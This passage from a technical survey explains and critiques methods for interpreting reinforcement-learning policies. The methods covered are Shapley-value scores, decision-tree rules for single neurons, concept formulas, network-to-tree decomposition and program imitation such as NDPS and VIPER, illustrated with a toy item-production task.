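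Such checks are necessary because people can find a convincing reason for almost any score. In the 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues explained why one coordinate of a taxi mattered much more than the other while the taxi was driving to a passenger. They later reported that they had accidentally swapped the two scores. They attribute the faulty explanation to looking at only some of the feature combinations that go into the average.

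Summarising a whole policy in this way is also difficult. With the conditional method, a feature's behaviour scores for any action average to zero over the states the agent visits, and so do its prediction scores. In the production task, item 3's scores for making item 1 are 3/8 with both items 3 and 4, 1/8 with item 3 alone, −3/8 with item 4 alone and −1/8 with neither. These scores cancel out, although item 3 is essential for making item 1. Outcome scores need not cancel out, but the researchers say it is unclear how useful their average is.

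### Making the calculation affordable

With n features there are 2ⁿ feature sets, which is 65,536 for the 16 squares of Minesweeper and about 69 billion for 36 features. Each set requires an average over states. Outcome scores take even more computation, because every combination of a state and a set defines a different policy to evaluate. Beechey and colleagues regard their Minesweeper game as about the limit for exact calculation.

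One can instead sample random orders of the features, but the sampling must start again for every state and whenever the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the scores for all states. Their method, FastSVERL, works in two stages for behaviour scores:

1. A first network receives a state with some features masked and tries to predict the policy's action probability in the full state. Several full states may fit what it sees, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which is the conditional g(C).
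2. A second network outputs one score per feature. Training picks random sets of features and reduces the squared error (g(C) − g(∅) − Σ φ̂ᵢ)², where the sum runs over the estimated scores φ̂ᵢ of the features in C. The method draws the sets with weights chosen so that the best solution is the Shapley values, and then adds the same correction to every score so that they have the right total.

Prediction scores work the same way, but outcome scores need another network that learns returns under partial information. After training, a single pass through the last network gives the scores for any state.

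Beechey and Şimşek compared the estimates with exact results in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01, both for the networks that estimate g(C) and for the outcome scores. A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1, which would be large for behaviour scores, since some in the production task are only 1/8. Errors in the first network also made the second less accurate.

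Computing exact scores is infeasible in larger versions, so the researchers measured how many training updates the networks needed to converge. These are the figures for behaviour scores.

| Features | States, at least | Updates, first network | Updates, second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

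The number of feature sets grows by a factor of 4,096 from the first row to the last, while the training needed hardly changes. This is good evidence that the method remains practical with more features. The results don't show that it remains accurate, because the second network learns to match the first network's estimates, which may be wrong. For outcome scores, the second network's final training error rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36. The researchers did not record computing time, so training speed can be judged only by the number of updates.

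A variant removes the first network and replaces g(C) with the action probability in one randomly drawn state that matches the known features. A single draw is a poor estimate, but the errors average out during training. In the small Mastermind game, this variant halved the total training and did as well as using exact values of g(C). The variant requires a way to draw matching states, which is difficult when there are many features or when they vary continuously, because few recorded states will match.

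The estimates can also track an agent that is still learning. The error stayed fairly low with 10 or more updates to the explanation networks per policy update, but with only one or two, it rose sharply when the agent's play improved quickly. Beechey and Şimşek have not tested the explanations on people but describe such studies as essential.

### One score for features that work together

Adding up separate scores can hide how features combine. For example, suppose one policy takes an action whenever the agent holds item 3, item 4 or both, and another takes it with probability 1/2, plus 1/4 for each of the two items the agent holds. In state 0011 both policies are certain to take the action, and both have an average probability of 3/4 over all states. Items 3 and 4 also score 1/8 each under both policies. Yet if the agent lost item 3, the first policy would still be certain to take the action,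 while the second would take it with probability 3/4.

With few features, one can report g(C) for every set. As the known items go from none to one to both, the first policy's probabilities are 3/4, 1 and 1, and the second's are 3/4, 7/8 and 1. With 16 features, there are 65,536 sets, too many to read. For robotics and vision, where there may be thousands of features, Beechey and colleagues suggest a method that scores groups of features. It would give items 3 and 4 a joint score of 1/4 under both policies. This avoids splitting the score arbitrarily between them, but it doesn't show that knowing either item alone raises the probability to 1 under the first policy.

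In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues warn that the scores measure statistical contributions, not causes or the agent's internal reasoning. To find out what the agent would do without item 3, one can remove that item and run the policy once, provided the agent could encounter the changed state.

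## Reading logic programs from single neurons

Shapley values, like most heat maps, depend only on what a network outputs for given inputs. Wang and colleagues instead study the neurons between input and output. They assume that a network learns a task as a set of strategies, such as keeping a steady gait or recovering from a slip, and that each neuron should ideally represent one strategy. A short rule for each neuron would then explain the policy, and a person could tell which strategy is active by looking at a few numbers.

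A network is disentangled if each neuron corresponds to one factor of variation, meaning one aspect of the situation or the behaviour. In an entangled network, several neurons share a strategy or one neuron mixes several strategies, so even four neurons can be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues use their rules to describe single neurons. They also use them to measure how disentangled a network is, and propose this as a measure of how interpretable the policy is.

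### From responses to rules and back

The algorithm handles each neuron separately.

1. Run the trained policy and record the state and the neuron's response at every step. The experiments used 100 runs, of up to 100 steps for the pendulum and the car and up to 1,000 for the two-legged runner.
2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the response from the state.
3. Follow each decision path to its leaf and join its tests with "and". The result is a logic program.
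4. Train a classifier that predicts the path from the neuron's response alone.

One neuron in a pendulum policy has five paths, including this one:

angular velocity > 0.44 and −1.31 < angle ≤ 1.44.

The angle is in radians, with 0 meaning upright, and a positive velocity means clockwise. The path therefore applies when the pendulum is turning clockwise in roughly the upper half of its circle. Wang and colleagues interpret it as a strategy for steadying the pendulum near the top.

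The fourth step is needed because it may be impossible to measure the true state once a robot is in use. The classifier is a second decision tree whose only input is the neuron's response, so it divides the range of responses into intervals and assigns a path to each. In one policy for the runner, a response of −0.914 or less from one neuron indicates a path that the researchers associate with flipping forward, so an operator could use that neuron to warn of a flip.

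The settings keep the rules short. Each tree is at most three tests deep, so a neuron can have at most eight paths. Every leaf must contain at least 10% of the recorded steps.

### One response with two possible causes

The unit relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) from the production task shows how the algorithm works and where it fails. It outputs 1 only if the agent holds both item 3 and item 4. Suppose the recording contains each of the eight non-terminal states once. The tree can test either item first equally well, so we start with item 3.

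| States | Response | Path in the tree | Path inferred from the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0001, 0100, 0101 | 0 | item 3 absent | item 3 absent |
| 0010, 0110 | 0 | item 3 held, item 4 absent | item 3 absent |
| 0011, 0111 | 1 | both held | both held |

The tree describes the unit perfectly, but two of its three paths predict a response of 0, and the classifier's only input is the response. Its best choice for 0 is "item 3 absent", which is true in four of the six states with that response and false in 0010 and 0110. More data would not help, because the unit's output is identical in all six. The correct interpretation of 0 is "item 3 or item 4 is missing". A decision path can't express this because it joins its tests only with "and", though other ways of describing neurons do allow "or".

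The rules also depend on how often the agent visits each state. In complete runs, one from each starting state, the agent visits 0010 more often than 0001, so the tree does better by testing item 4 first. The paths for the same unit are then "item 4 absent", "item 4 held, item 3 absent" and "both held".

A second neuron that outputs 1 whenever the agent holds item 3 could resolve the ambiguity. In state 0010, the two neurons' responses together show that the agent holds item 3 but not item 4. However, Wang and colleagues infer a path for each neuron separately before combining the paths, which in this state gives the contradictory results "item 3 absent" and "item 3 held".

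They call such a contradiction a logic conflict, and their average conflict scores range from 0.10 to 0.51 depending on the task and the network. A conflict always means that the interpreter has inferred at least one path wrongly, because the paths a state actually follows in the various trees are all true of that state and so can't contradict each other. This rules out the other explanation they suggest, that the policy has learned incompatible strategies.

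Wang and colleagues also measure the accuracy of an inferred path as the share of its tests that hold in the true state. In the example above, this share is 0.75. For the real policies, it ranges from 0.24 to 0.47 for the pendulum, 0.48 to 0.59 for the runner and 0.52 to 0.62 for the car. These results are poor, because picking a branch at random at every test would satisfy about half of the tests. The pendulum figures are so low that the code that computed them may have used a stricter criterion than the printed formula, perhaps counting only paths that are right in every test. Under either criterion, an operator who relied only on the pendulum policy's neurons would receive a lot of false information. Someone who can measure the state avoids this problem by following the first tree directly.

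### Three measures of disentanglement

The simplest measure is the variance of a neuron's response among the steps that follow the same path. Wang and colleagues rescale the responses to between 0 and 1 and average the variance over all paths and neurons. A low value means a neuron's responses on each path usually fall within a narrow range. If a neuron's responses were spread evenly over its range and the tree explained none of the variation, the variance would be about 0.083. The neuron in the example scores a perfect 0, even though its response is the same on two of its paths.

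Their second measure adapts the mutual information gap from *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018). Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. As *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) defines it,

I(c; z) = H(z) − H(z | c),

where H is entropy, here a measure of uncertainty in bits. For each factor of variation, the gap compares the unit that carries the most information about it with the runner-up. If two units carry nearly the same information, the gap is small and the factor counts as entangled.

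The original gap is for models whose true factors are known, such as the type of object in an image and the angle of view. Nobody has such a list for a robot's strategies, so Wang and colleagues use every path from every neuron's tree as a stand-in. Many of these paths overlap. A neuron that responds to moving forward fast will also carry some information about moving forward slowly, without being entangled in any interesting sense. They therefore correct the runner-up's score:

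gap = average over paths P of [ I(z*; P) − maxⱼ ( I(zⱼ; P) − I(zⱼ; P; Qⱼ) ) ] / H(P).

Here z* is the neuron with the most information about P, zⱼ is any other neuron, and Qⱼ is the path that zⱼ carries the most information about. The term with three variables is the part of zⱼ's information about P that Qⱼ accounts for.

In the example, the path "both held" has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The first unit determines the path completely and so carries all 0.81 bits, while the unit for item 3 carries 0.31. Without the correction, the gap would be (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62. But the unit for item 3 carries this information only because an agent that holds both items must hold item 3. The correction removes that information, and the gap rises to 1.

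The gap for the path "item 3 held, item 4 absent" is only 0.38 even after the correction, because neither unit alone identifies that path. This ambiguity shows up in the gap but not in the variance.

Wang and colleagues can't compute the correction exactly, so they use a lower bound on the information left to the runner-up. Since the formula subtracts this quantity, the approximation can make the reported gaps too large but not too small.

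*FAVAE* (2019) points out another weakness. If a single unit carries the information about every factor, the runner-up has almost none, and the gap is large although everything is mixed together. The third measure, modularity, addresses this by looking at one neuron at a time. It finds the neuron's best-matching path k* and penalises information about all the others:

modularity = average over neurons of 1 − Σ Iₖ² / [ (K − 1) Iₖ*² ].

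K is the number of paths, the sum leaves out k*, and each Iₖ in the sum includes the same correction. Both units in the example score 1. The real networks all score between 0.90 and 0.99, so their scores do little to distinguish them.

All three measures are partly circular because they score neurons against paths from trees fitted to those same neurons. A high score shows that the responses match simple rules about the chosen state variables, but not that the network uses those rules to solve the task.

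### Six kinds of network on three tasks

Wang and colleagues compared six kinds of small network. The simplest is an ordinary fully connected network without memory. The other five are recurrent, so a neuron's response also depends on earlier responses. The GRU and the LSTM are standard recurrent designs. The ODE-RNN, the closed-form continuous-time network (CfC) and the neural circuit policy (NCP) use differential equations, or an approximation to them, to determine how the responses change over time.

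An NCP has four layers: sensory neurons, interneurons, command neurons and motor neurons. Only some of the possible connections exist between them. The response x of a neuron changes according to

dx/dt = −x/τ + f · (A − x),

where τ and A are constants and f is a learned function of the inputs and responses. Without f, the response would fade to 0 at a rate set by τ. A positive f pulls it towards A instead, and a larger f pulls faster, so the speed of the neuron's reaction depends on what it receives. In the NCPs, the researchers interpreted the command neurons. Two of them, Hasani and Rus, had also helped to develop this kind of network.

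The tasks were Pendulum, HalfCheetah and lane-keeping in a driving simulator. Pendulum rewards keeping a pendulum upright with little effort, and HalfCheetah rewards a simulated runner for moving forward. Only these two involve reinforcement learning, because the driving policy learned from recorded controls. The table gives the mutual information gap, where higher is better.

| Network | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Driving |
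|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.301 | 0.182 | 0.135 |
| GRU | 0.276 | 0.183 | 0.161 |
| LSTM | 0.230 | 0.145 | 0.195 |
| ODE-RNN | 0.306 | 0.188 | 0.159 |
| CfC | 0.289 | 0.160 | 0.139 |
| NCP | 0.365 | 0.216 | 0.390 |

The NCP had the largest gap in every task, but the LSTM had a lower variance in Pendulum (0.0216 against 0.0240) and a higher modularity in driving (0.985 against 0.977). The GRU's rules were slightly fewer and shorter in driving. In the other two tasks, the NCP's rules were clearly the simplest. In HalfCheetah, it had 3.9 paths per neuron, compared with 5.6 to 6.0 for the other networks.

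The NCP's lead is less certain than the table suggests. It led the next-best network by 0.06 in Pendulum and 0.03 in HalfCheetah, but the standard deviation of its own gap across training runs was 0.05 and 0.04 respectively. Its lead in driving is much larger, but the paper gives only a single figure for each network, with no measure of variation.

Networks with simpler rules did not clearly perform worse. The NCP earned the highest average reward in HalfCheetah and completed the driving course without a crash. In Pendulum its average reward was among the lowest, at −557 against −468 for the LSTM, although its results varied widely between runs. The ODE-RNN never learned to drive properly and covered only 42% of the course, so its driving figures describe the neurons of a failed policy.

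In the appendix, Wang and colleagues refit the Pendulum trees to check whether the networks' ranking changed. They varied how heavily they pruned the trees and the minimum share of steps in each leaf (1%, 10% or 20%). They report that the leading network stays the same on most measures. On the gap, it changes in only one case, when each leaf must contain at least 20% of the steps. There, the fully connected network scored 0.380 and the NCP 0.343.

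### Whether a larger gap goes with simpler explanations

To connect these measures to human understanding, Wang and colleagues rely on *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which tested how well people use sets of if-then rules. The rules concerned the food preferences and medical treatment of invented aliens, so that nobody could use prior knowledge. The researchers wrote the rules by hand to control their length, the number of repeated terms and the number of newly defined concepts, or "cognitive chunks". Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing the inputs would affect it. Chunks affected performance more than repeated terms did.

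Wang and colleagues use two of these properties as proxies for interpretability. They measure explanation size by the number of paths per neuron and the number of tests per path, and they count each new symbol in a logic program as a cognitive chunk. The second measure is a loose fit, because a symbol such as a joint angle in a robot's rule is simply an input. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier report on the alien experiments, a chunk is a new concept built from several inputs. For example, an alien that is "checking the news" or "coughing" counts as "windy".

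They then calculated how closely the ranking by each measure of disentanglement agrees with the ranking by simplicity. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none. These are the figures for the gap.

| Task | Number of paths | Length of paths | Cognitive chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.427 | 0.505 | 0.449 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.422 | 0.504 | 0.481 |
| Driving | 0.657 | 0.771 | 0.771 |

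In Pendulum, variance and modularity had almost no positive correlation with simplicity, and in driving their correlations were weaker than the gap's. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap agrees best with explanation quality throughout, but in HalfCheetah variance agreed better with the number of paths (0.512).

They also suggest that the agreement improves as tasks become more complex, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlations for driving exactly match those obtained by ranking each of the six networks once, and with six data points a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

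Another problem is that both measures being compared come from the same trees. In the appendix, when Wang and colleagues pruned the Pendulum trees more heavily, which tends to leave fewer paths, the gap rose for all six networks, although the networks had not changed. Larger leaves had the same effect on five of the six. Simple trees can therefore produce a large gap by themselves. In the main comparison, every network within a task had the same tree settings, so simpler trees there do reflect something about the neurons, but the correlation doesn't independently confirm that people would understand those neurons better.

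The appendix does include a small experiment with people. Ten participants saw the car's camera image and the logic programs inferred from the policy's neurons, and had to choose which of two steering angles the car would take next. The angles pointed in opposite directions, and participants could also answer that they didn't know. (The paper gives the total as 144 questions but describes only 124, half of them about NCPs.)

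| Policy | Correct answers | Questions where the rules did not seem unhelpful |
|---|---|---|
| NCP | 64.8% | 97.1% |
| Other networks | 60.3% | 81.4% |

Wang and colleagues take accuracy above 50% as a sign that the programs help. But people can also guess from a left-hand bend in the camera image that the car will steer left. Without a group that saw only the image, nobody can tell how much the programs added. The difference of 4.5 percentage points between the two kinds of policy is also smaller than the standard deviations of 6.5 and 5.3 points. Wang and colleagues describe their study as a minimal experiment and call for a more rigorous one.

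### The gait neuron and the tripping neuron

The most striking examples come from two command neurons of an NCP that controls the runner. Neuron 7's response cycles with the phases of the gait. Its tree first uses the angle of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to separate when the runner is on the ground from when it is in the air, and further tests pick out lift-off and touchdown. Nobody labelled these phases for the network or the tree, so this is good evidence that a single neuron can follow a recognisable part of a behaviour.

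Neuron 3 has two paths that Wang and colleagues associate with tripping. In one, a foot touches down too early, and in the other, the runner begins to flip forward. To test this, they used the neuron's response to find all the steps on each path, and compared the reward (the distance the runner moves forward) over the next four steps with the reward after all other steps.

| Path | After 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
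|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early touchdown | 5.405 | 5.414 | 6.048 | 6.730 |
| All steps except early touchdown | 6.235 | 6.233 | 6.031 | 5.813 |
| Forward flip | 7.145 | 6.431 | 5.392 | 4.998 |
| All steps except forward flip | 5.360 | 5.794 | 6.425 | 6.664 |

They argue that an early touchdown slows the runner immediately, while a flip first throws the body forward and then leaves it in a poor position to continue. The numbers are consistent with this explanation, but also with a harmless one in which the neuron tracks the normal changes in speed within a stride.

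If all the rows in the table come from the same recordings, the overall average must be the same whichever path one separates out. For that to hold, the "early touchdown" path must cover about 24% of all steps and the "forward flip" path about 38%. Both comparisons then give an average of about 6.03 in every column. A robot that was flipping over in more than a third of its steps would be unlikely to keep such a steady pace, so most of the "forward flip" steps are more likely normal running.

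The settings require every leaf to contain at least 10% of the recorded steps, so an accident that occurs in 1% of them must share a path with more ordinary situations. Using a neuron as an alarm for such accidents would take smaller leaves and recordings with enough failures.

### Neurons the policy can do without

Wang and colleagues used the rules to look for neurons in the driving NCP that had little influence on the policy. Two of the eight command neurons, numbers 3 and 4, responded mainly to the car's speed, which seemed unnecessary for staying in the lane. The algorithm found no useful test for neuron 7, so that neuron had no rule. The researchers then removed one neuron at a time and measured how much of the course the car completed without a crash.

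| Neuron removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of course completed | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 1.00 |

The three neurons suspected of being unnecessary could be removed, but the car needed each of the other five to drive properly. This is the best evidence in the paper that the rules can be useful to an engineer, because they led to a prediction about the network that could have been false. However, the evidence comes from only one policy, and the length of a rule did not indicate its importance. Neuron 1 has the shortest possible program, a single test of whether the heading error exceeds 0.05 radians, yet removing it severely impaired the car's driving.

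### Memory, state variables and size

The logic programs describe one moment at a time. A recurrent neuron can respond differently in the same state depending on what happened before, but its decision tree receives only the current state and treats the difference as noise. This limitation affects five of the six networks, including the NCP. Wang and colleagues suggest replacing the programs with temporal logic rules, which can express conditions such as "since" and "until", or using decision trees that handle sequences.

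The accuracy of the rules also depends on which variables people choose to record. If someone had recorded item 4 but not item 3 in the production task, the tree for relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) would predict 0 without item 4 and ½ with it, although the unit never outputs ½. From the high variance on the path with item 4, a reader could tell that something was missing, but not what.

Program size is a problem even for these networks. In HalfCheetah, the programs for ten neurons contain 81 threshold tests for the NCP and 171 for the fully connected network. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on a Decision Transformer, a policy with an architecture similar to a language model's, and interpreted 128 neurons in its last hidden layer. The transformer had low variance (0.007) and high modularity (0.981), but its gap of 0.167 was below the NCP's in the same task.

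With four paths per neuron, 128 neurons would produce more than 500 rules, far too many to read. Wang and colleagues therefore combined the neurons into ten principal components, weighted sums that captured 82% of the variation in the responses, and extracted paths from the components. The resulting programs are much shorter, but each describes a mixture of 128 neurons. They leave open whether the smaller set of paths keeps the information in the full set.

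## Other routes from a policy network to symbolic rules

Wang and colleagues fit a tree to each neuron's response. Other researchers extract rules from a policy by searching for a logical formula that is true whenever a neuron is active, by rewriting the whole network as a tree that gives the same outputs, or by searching for a new program that imitates the network's actions. The resulting rules can look alike, but they support different conclusions about the network.

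### Matching a neuron with a formula

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) starts from concepts that people choose. A concept is a true-or-false statement about the state, such as "the player's cards add up to 17".

1. Record the neuron's response in many states, and count the neuron as active wherever the response is above a threshold, here 0.
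2. Note in which of these states each concept is true.
3. Combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and score each formula by its Jaccard similarity to the neuron. This is the number of states where the neuron is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds.
4. Keep the ten best formulas, combine them further, and stop at a length of five. (This procedure is a beam search.)

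The unit relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) from the production task is active in two of the eight non-terminal states, 0011 and 0111. "Item 3 held" is true in four states, including those two, so it scores 2/4 = 0.5. "Item 3 held and item 4 held" scores 1. Unlike a decision path, a formula such as "item 3 or item 4 missing" can also describe exactly when the unit is inactive.

However, the threshold discards the size of the response. A unit that computes relu(x₃ + x₄) outputs 1 if the agent holds one of the two items and 2 if it holds both. The rule "item 3 held or item 4 held" gets a perfect score of 1 for this unit but omits the doubling. A tree fitted to the response would show it.

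Jiang and colleagues tested the method on LunarLander and Blackjack, a card game in which the player tries to get closer to 21 than the dealer without going over. The networks have layers of 64 units, and the researchers interpreted the second hidden layer. They sampled 10,000 states for each task and skipped neurons active in 5% of them or fewer. The Blackjack concepts cover each possible sum of the player's cards, each card the dealer can show, and whether the player has a usable ace. The Blackjack network outputs one action value for "stick" (take no more cards) and one for "hit" (take another).

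| Neuron | Best formula | Overlap | Weight to "stick" | Weight to "hit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | sum is 17 to 21 | 0.92 | 0.371 | 0.157 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7 to 10 | 0.89 | −0.195 | −0.083 |
| 6 | sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.078 | −0.189 |
| 13 | sum is 6 to 10 | 0.79 | −0.811 | −0.352 |
| 60 | no ace and sum 20 or sum 21 and dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 |

The weights connect each formula to the action. When neuron 28 is active, it raises the value of "stick" more than that of "hit", which suits a high hand. Neuron 13 lowers both values but lowers that of "stick" more, so it favours taking a card, which suits a low hand.

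A formula that is true in every state has an overlap score equal to the share of states in which the neuron is active, so "always" would score 0.89 for a neuron that is active 89% of the time. Neuron 6's formula rules out only three sums, and its score may be high partly because the neuron is nearly always active. For neuron 60, an overlap of 0.60 means that in 40% of the states where the neuron is active or the formula is true, only one of the two holds. Jiang and colleagues describe this neuron as handling hands of 20 or 21 without an ace against a dealer's ten, which is more precise than the score justifies. The formula is also printed without brackets, so it can be read in more than one way.

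### Changing the state or changing the neuron

To check their formulas, Jiang and colleagues changed the state so that a formula became false. In Blackjack, with a sum of 20 against a dealer's 9, neuron 28's response was 2.044 and the agent stuck. With a sum of 14, the response fell to −1.030 and the agent took a card. In LunarLander, they moved the craft from the right of the landing pad to the left. Neuron 5's response fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the agent fired the main engine instead of the left one.

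The change in the neuron's response supports the formula, but this is a weak test in Blackjack. The three features allow at most 21 × 10 × 2 = 420 states, so the 10,000 samples probably already included the altered states.

The change in action is much weaker evidence about the neuron. A new state can change the response of every neuron in the layer, and any competent player sticks on 20 and takes a card on 14, whatever its neurons represent. Jiang and colleagues write that their method can control behaviour by manipulating neurons, but they never switch a neuron off or fix its response while keeping the state the same.

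The paper's numbers allow a rough estimate of each neuron's influence. If the responses feed directly into the two outputs, neuron 28 adds 2.044 × (0.371 − 0.157), or about 0.44, to the lead of "stick" over "hit" for the hand of 20. Neuron 17 reduces that lead by only about 0.12 when a player with 15 faces a dealer's 9. Whether either amount determines the action depends on the total lead in that state, which the paper does not report.

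### A network rewritten as a tree

Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, obtain rules that match the network exactly. Their method uses networks of relu neurons, each of which outputs either 0 or its weighted sum. Once we know which neurons are active, the action scores are linear functions of the input. We can therefore write the network as a tree. Each inner node tests whether one neuron's sum is positive, and each leaf holds the linear formulas for one combination of active and inactive neurons.

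Two neurons are enough for the production task:

n₁ = relu(x₃ + x₄ − 1) and n₂ = relu(x₄ − x₃).

The score for making item 1 is n₁, for item 2 it is 0, for item 3 it is n₂, and for item 4 it is a constant ½. The agent takes the action with the highest score. This policy is optimal because n₁ is 1 only if the agent holds both items, and n₂ is 1 only if it holds item 4 without item 3. The tree has four leaves.

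| x₃ + x₄ − 1 > 0? | x₄ − x₃ > 0? | Scores for items 1, 3 and 4 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0, 0, ½ | make item 4 |
| no | yes | 0, x₄ − x₃, ½ | make item 3 |
| yes | no | x₃ + x₄ − 1, 0, ½ | make item 1 |
| yes | yes | x₃ + x₄ − 1, x₄ − x₃, ½ | never reached |

This tree computes the same function as the network, so it matches the network in every state, whereas a tree fitted to recorded data can be wrong in states missing from the recording. But the tree in the example is easy to read only because the weights are simple. In a trained network, each test usually involves a weighted sum of all the inputs, and if there are several hidden layers, the test for a later neuron also depends on which earlier ones are active. The method does not work for smooth activation functions such as tanh.

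The tree also grows exponentially. With one hidden layer of d neurons, it has 2^(d+1) − 1 nodes, which is 7 for the example, 127 for six neurons, and about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ for 64.

### Parts of a policy as skills

Each subtree is itself a policy that behaves like the original network with some neurons fixed as active or inactive. If we fix n₁ as inactive in the example, the agent never makes item 1. Starting with no items, it makes item 4, item 3 and item 4 again, then keeps trying to make item 4 without effect. This sub-policy amounts to "collect items 3 and 4", which would help an agent whose new goal is item 2, since item 2 needs both.

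Alikhasi and Lelis use sub-policies of a policy network to speed up learning on new tasks. They let each sub-policy run for a fixed number of steps and offer it to the agent as one extra action, called an option. Each neuron can be fixed as active, fixed as inactive or left free, so d neurons in one hidden layer give 3^d candidate sub-policies, or 729 for six neurons.

The method chooses among the options by the Levin loss, which estimates how many steps an agent acting at random would need to find a successful sequence. The loss equals the length of the sequence divided by the probability of choosing it. To make item 2 from nothing, the agent must pick the correct action from four possibilities four times in a row, so the loss is 4 / (1/4)⁴ = 1,024. Adding the option "collect items 3 and 4 for three steps" gives the agent five possibilities but only two decisions to make, so the loss falls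 to 4 / (1/5)² = 100. An option that rarely helps raises the loss, because it adds a possibility without reducing the number of decisions.

The researchers used policy networks with only six hidden neurons so that they could consider every sub-policy. They trained them on small grids with a single wall and then gave the resulting options to agents in larger grids with four rooms. In the hardest layout, only the agents with these options learned an optimal policy. In one example, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. Options made from whole policies did not achieve this, so cutting the policies into parts did help. (Before averaging, the researchers dropped the worst 20% of runs for every method.)

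These results show that the parts are useful, but not that people can understand them. Alikhasi and Lelis illustrate their options by showing the action sequences the options produce, not the tests in the tree.

### A program that imitates a driver

Most research on programs for policies does not examine the network's neurons. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) introduced Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS) in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* and tested it mainly on a car-racing simulator. The user first supplies a sketch, a grammar that limits the program's form. For the car, the sketch allows programs that switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering. A PID controller adds three weighted terms: the gap between a sensor reading and its target, the sum of recent gaps, and the latest change in the reading.

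1. Train a neural network to drive, and record its sensor readings and actions over a lap.
2. Find a program allowed by the sketch whose actions on those readings are close to the network's.
3. Drive a lap with the program, compute what the network would have done at each point, and add these cases to the record.
4. Search among programs of similar structure for one that matches the enlarged record better, and repeat from step 3 until the reward stops improving.

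The third step is necessary because an imperfect program soon steers the car into positions that the network would have avoided, which the first recording does not cover. Without this step, the search found no program that could finish a race on either training track.

One program for the accelerator uses only two of the 29 sensors. It aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, and 0.40 otherwise. The rest of the calculation is the same in both cases.

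| Driver | Easier track | Harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| NDPS program | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Program without "if" | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program found without the network | 2:07.09 | none within 12 hours |

The network clearly helps the search. In the third row, however, all the branching saves only 0.04 seconds on the easier track, so a reader who takes a condition in such a program to be an important piece of strategy could easily be wrong.

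Verma and colleagues also proved properties of the programs, for instance that the accelerator command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next if the engine speed has hardly changed over the last few readings. Their network was too large for the verification tools of the time. A proof about the program is valuable if the program drives the car, but it guarantees nothing about the network.

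The program is also a poor guide to how the network behaves. Its steering varied far less than the network's, with a standard deviation of 0.13 on the easier track compared with 0.60. On four tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished every race and the network crashed every time, so studying the program would explain very little about why the network crashes.

Imitation needs only a record of states and actions, so the player need not be a network. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026) learned logical rules for chess from 1,297 positions and moves in beginners' online games. The rules came closer to the beginners' moves than random play did, but this does not show that they describe the beginners' neurons.

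### Trees that give more weight to risky states

VIPER, the algorithm that Solar Lezama, Pu and Bastani (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, imitates a network with a decision tree. Like NDPS, it repeatedly runs the imitator and adds the network's choices in the states that come up. This procedure comes from DAgger, an earlier imitation algorithm. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that DAgger uses only the teacher's actions and ignores its action values. VIPER uses those values to give each state the weight

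w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a).

For an agent that always takes its best action, this is the same quantity as state importance in HIGHLIGHTS, which uses it to choose which states to show a person. Here it determines which states the tree must get right.

Suppose a tree for the production task may contain only one test, and each of the eight states occurs once. The best test is whether the agent holds item 4. An agent without item 4 should make it. When the agent has item 4, it should make item 3 in two states and item 1 in the other two, so the two actions tie if the states are unweighted. VIPER gives state 0011 a weight of 4 and every other state a weight of 1, which favours item 1 by 5 to 2. The resulting tree finishes the task from the four states in which the agent holds item 3, whereas a tree that chose item 3 would never finish it.

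The weight overstates the possible loss, though, because it reflects the loss from making item 2, while the tree's only alternative was item 3, which wastes a single step. For networks that provide only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of action values.

Solar Lezama and colleagues report that VIPER's trees performed as well as the original networks in three tasks, one of which was a version of Pong that describes the game in symbols instead of pixels. They also proved that the tree for a simpler game based on Pong never loses and that the tree for balancing a pole on a cart is stable. VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, but *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* finds that they don't achieve the best possible performance for their size.

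### Whether programs generalise better than networks

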